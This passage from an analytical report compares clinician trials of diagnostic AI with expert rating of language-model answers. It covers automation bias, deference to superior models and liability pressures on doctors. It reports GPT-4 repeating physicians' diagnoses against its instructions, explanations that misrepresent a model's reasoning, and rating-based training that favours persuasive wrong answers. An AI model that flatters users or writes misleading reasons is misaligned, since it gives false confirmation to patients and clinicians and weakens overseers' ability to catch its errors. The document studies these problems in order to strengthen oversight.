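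### Judging an answer instead of making a diagnosis

Clinicians and raters both read a case, a proposed diagnosis and usually some reasons, then decide whether the diagnosis is correct. But only the clinician has to complete the last of the four steps, which is to reach the right diagnosis. In the Chengdu study, a haematologist who rejected ten wrong suggestions still had to name the rare disease, which a rater would not have had to do.

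Final accuracy therefore tends to understate how well clinicians would do as raters. How often they accepted a wrong diagnosis is a better guide. In Spitzer's experiment, that rate varied greatly with the format of GPT-4's answer.

Rating is harder in other ways. A physician can examine the patient again or order another test, while a rater has only the case as written. A rater asked to pick the better of two answers has to favour one even if both are wrong.

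Reasoning also has no answer key. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) and *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), physicians diagnosed vignettes with help from GPT-4. Other physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale, without knowing whether a person or the model had written them. The final diagnosis was worth only two points. Most of the other points went to findings for and against each possible diagnosis, which the graders scored using their own judgment.

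Graders in Everett's trial gave very similar scores (their agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect). They could still have been wrong, since the same fluent argument can impress two people.

Raters may have more time and better tools than clinicians. Goh's physicians typically spent less than nine minutes on a case with GPT-4, and participants in several of the image experiments took less than half a minute. A developer can give an expert an hour, a search engine and a colleague to consult. Raters should catch more errors with this help, but they will still miss some. Qazi's physicians had about 12 minutes per patient, and those given planted errors still scored lower.

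### Explanations made of words

Most of the experiments used heat maps, boxes or other marks on an image, whereas people who rate language models read prose. Clinicians in the JAMA trial may have failed because they did not know what the colour on a bone meant, and raters don't have to interpret such marks. We can therefore infer little about raters from the results for image explanations.

Fewer experiments have tested written reasons. In Spitzer's experiment, longer reasons made no clear difference to how often radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. More agreement is harmful only if it extends to wrong diagnoses. There is little evidence that written reasons make experts either worse or better at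 catching errors.

The reasons in Spitzer's experiment also filled only a paragraph or two, while a current model can write thousands of words of reasoning about one question. With a longer argument, an expert has more statements to check and less time for each.

Separate evidence, such as the scans that Spitzer's radiologists could check, probably matters more than length. In Everett's trial, one physician noticed that the model had described the patient as having a fever, although the vignette recorded a temperature of 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. When the physician pointed this out, the model's reply acknowledged the mistake. The physician could easily confirm the error because the temperature was on the page. A rater who reads a long argument about an unfamiliar subject may have nothing to check it against.

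A rater who scores the reasoning itself has a further problem, because a language model's explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A clinician can accept this if the diagnosis is right, but a developer who rewards such an explanation may be rewarding only how well it is written.

Layout can also affect ratings. In Bokov's benchmark, structured reports scored higher on average than free-form ones for seven of the eight models. The structure may have improved the medical content, or the physicians whose ratings were used to calibrate the judge may have preferred it. In Chu's study, layout affected trust but not accuracy.

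### Errors that training can select

The weakest premise in applying these trials to experts who rate AI reasoning is that both groups see similar errors. In the trials, either the experimenters planted the errors or a working model made them, and nobody then adjusted the model according to which errors the participants had accepted. Training on expert ratings does adjust the model this way, so if experts reward a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, the model becomes more likely to give answers like it.

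Everett and colleagues discuss one form of this problem, sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users instead of correcting them. They cite research linking it to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People tend to rate agreement and flattery favourably, so a model can learn to agree with someone who is wrong.

In their own trial, GPT-4 readily repeated physicians' ideas. Some physicians entered their diagnoses before the model analysed the case, and the team had instructed the model to disregard those diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received them and 3% when it had not.

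This does not prove that training on ratings was the cause, because any text a language model receives can influence what it writes next. Repeating a correct diagnosis is not an error either. But the physicians were supposed to receive an independent second opinion, and many had their own opinion repeated to them. When that opinion was wrong, the physician received the same false confirmation as Rosbach's pathologists.

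The trials may therefore understate how hard it is to catch the errors of a model trained on experts' ratings. The difference is smaller for experiments that used GPT-4's natural errors, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 on human feedback. Training on ratings also helps by removing many of the errors that raters do catch.

### An invented example

Seeing a model's reasons can improve an expert's verdicts overall while leading the expert to accept more wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and an expert accepts or rejects each answer. Without reasons, the expert accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. With reasons, the expert accepts 95% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. The number of correct verdicts rises from 86 to 87, but the number of wrong answers accepted rises from 6 to 9.

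| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 6 | 9 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 86 | 87 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 7.7% | 10.6% |

When the AI gives reasons, the expert catches 11 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 14, so a developer who trains the model on accepted answers would train it on more mistakes. The expert's overall accuracy alone would not show this problem, because it rises slightly.

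At these acceptance rates, explanations improve the expert's verdicts only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. Models are most likely to fall below that on hard questions, where a developer most needs an expert.

The rise from 30% to 45% is probably somewhat high. Explanations raised agreement with wrong diagnoses by only about five points in Chanda's 2024 melanoma study, and not at all in Spitzer's study. If reasons raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by five points, the expert would give 89 correct verdicts instead of 86. The share of accepted answers that are wrong would still rise, from 7.7% to 8.4%, because the expert initially accepts a smaller share of wrong answers than of right ones, so adding five points is a larger proportional increase for the wrong answers.

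The example can also show what training does. Suppose that experts accept the arguments for ten of the 20 wrong answers 70% of the time, and the arguments for the other ten 20% of the time. They then accept seven of the first ten and two of the others, which gives the nine in the table. If the developer trains the model until its answers have the same mix as the accepted ones, the model is right 89% of the time instead of 80%. But most of its remaining errors come with the more persuasive arguments, so experts accept 59% of them instead of 45%.

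In this example, training helps overall, because the number of wrong answers that experts accept falls from nine in 100 to about six. But each remaining error is harder to catch, and a developer who looks only at how often experts reject answers would overestimate the improvement.

### When the model is better than the expert

The expert in the example could usually tell right answers from wrong ones. This is harder when the model diagnoses more accurately than the expert, as it did in several studies.

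In Goh's trial of 50 physicians, GPT-4 alone outscored both those who could use it and those who could not. Its score comes from only 18 answers, three for each of six vignettes, and the researchers had carefully refined its prompt. Physicians wrote their own prompts, so some may have scored lower because they received worse advice rather than because they rejected good advice.

Everett and colleagues then gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's and criticise both. Physicians pasted in the whole vignette. Some saw the model's analysis first, and others had to answer before seeing it. Both groups did better than physicians without AI, but neither did better than the model alone. The abstract gives the model's median score, 90%, but the physicians' scores are means, so the fair comparison is with the model's mean score,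 87%.

The largest gap comes from a Microsoft study that *Science* published on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system uses several AI agents that challenge one another's conclusions, and it chooses questions and tests step by step, as a physician would. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the researchers compared it with generalist physicians on 304 notoriously hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency admissions. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the physicians could use textbooks and the internet on the hard cases. Physicians without these materials were right only 22% of the time, so the materials seem to have helped, but a large gap remained.

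| Study and measure | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, median reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, mean reasoning score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (physician first) | 87% |
| Microsoft, correct diagnoses on hard cases | 36.1% | – | 83.2% |
| Microsoft, correct diagnoses on emergency admissions | 46.8% | – | 80.3% |

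Deferring to the model improves average results if the model is right more often than the expert when they disagree. This was almost certainly true on Microsoft's hard cases. The system was wrong on about 17 cases in 100, so the physicians could have been right on at most 17 that it got wrong. Even if they were right on all 17, the 47-point gap in accuracy means that the system was right on 64 cases that they got wrong. This assumes that the cases the physicians saw were typical of the full set. A generalist who overruled the system without a specific reason would usually have been making a mistake.

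Microsoft's comparison exaggerates what a hospital would gain, because hospitals normally refer such obscure cases to specialists. The researchers also stress that they used a controlled benchmark. But the advantage also appeared in emergency admissions, so it is not confined to obscure diseases.

A display that makes people defer more can improve their decisions when the model is this good. Everett's physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps if they saw the model's analysis first (p = 0.026). Everett and colleagues suspect that the analysis is more persuasive before the physician has finished thinking. If so, asking clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the model's, one of the proposed safeguards against automation bias, would have reduced the benefit to these physicians.

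Among the physicians in Everett's trial who gave their own answer first, consulting the model raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, usually by a single point. A hospital would happily accept that tradeoff, but someone overseeing the model needs to know about the 12 cases where the score fell, and physicians who always defer to the model will never report them.

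An expert who accepts everything does as well as the model on average, but cannot notice when it gets worse, such as after an update or with a new group of patients. Suppose the invented model's accuracy drops from 80% to 60%. Without reasons, the expert's acceptance rate would fall from 78% to 66%, which might alert the developer. With reasons, it would fall from 85% to 75%, a slightly weaker signal. An expert who always defers would accept 100% both times. A legal power to override the model, like the one the EU's AI Act requires, is of little use to an expert who never has grounds to use it.

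Raters also have trouble judging how much better a superior model is. Most of GPT-4's points in Goh's and Everett's trials depended on physicians' opinions of its reasoning. If its lists of findings convinced the graders more than they should have, its real lead over the physicians was smaller than it appeared. This is less of a concern in Microsoft's comparison, which counted correct diagnoses. Developers can also test their raters on cases with known answers by mixing in wrong answers and counting how many the raters accept.

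### The cost of disagreeing with AI

Physicians may also defer to AI because disagreeing with it is legally risky. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research led by Michael Bernstein, who also ran the chest X-ray experiment with boxes and record-keeping. In simulated malpractice suits, mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a CT scan. When an AI had flagged the abnormality, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had also missed it.

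The study had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In that article, Bernstein warns that missing something the AI found could be legally worse than missing it without AI.

In both cases the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, so the study does not show that jurors punish doctors who correctly overrule an AI. Such doctors are seldom sued, because no patient has been harmed. But a radiologist who is unsure whether the AI is right has a reason to agree with it, even against their own reading of the scan, because a mistake carries less legal risk if they agreed with the AI.

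Fear of liability should weaken radiologists' resistance to AI errors most when the error is a false alarm. A radiologist who dismisses a flag risks a lawsuit over a missed disease, while following a false alarm mostly leads to an unnecessary scan. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine. When the AI misses a disease, ordering another scan carries little legal risk, but a radiologist who also misses it can expect more lenient jurors.

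Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Bettelheim also reports that Bernstein's team later found that double-checking the AI's results could lower a doctor's legal risk, if the doctor has time for it.

Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst* that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. If such laws protected physicians who followed the AI but not those who reasonably overruled it, agreeing with the AI would become even safer for them.

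Experts who rate answers for a developer do not face malpractice suits, but their employer can create a similar incentive. If a company drops raters who often disagree with their colleagues or with an AI judge, a rater who spots an error the others missed has a reason to keep quiet about it.
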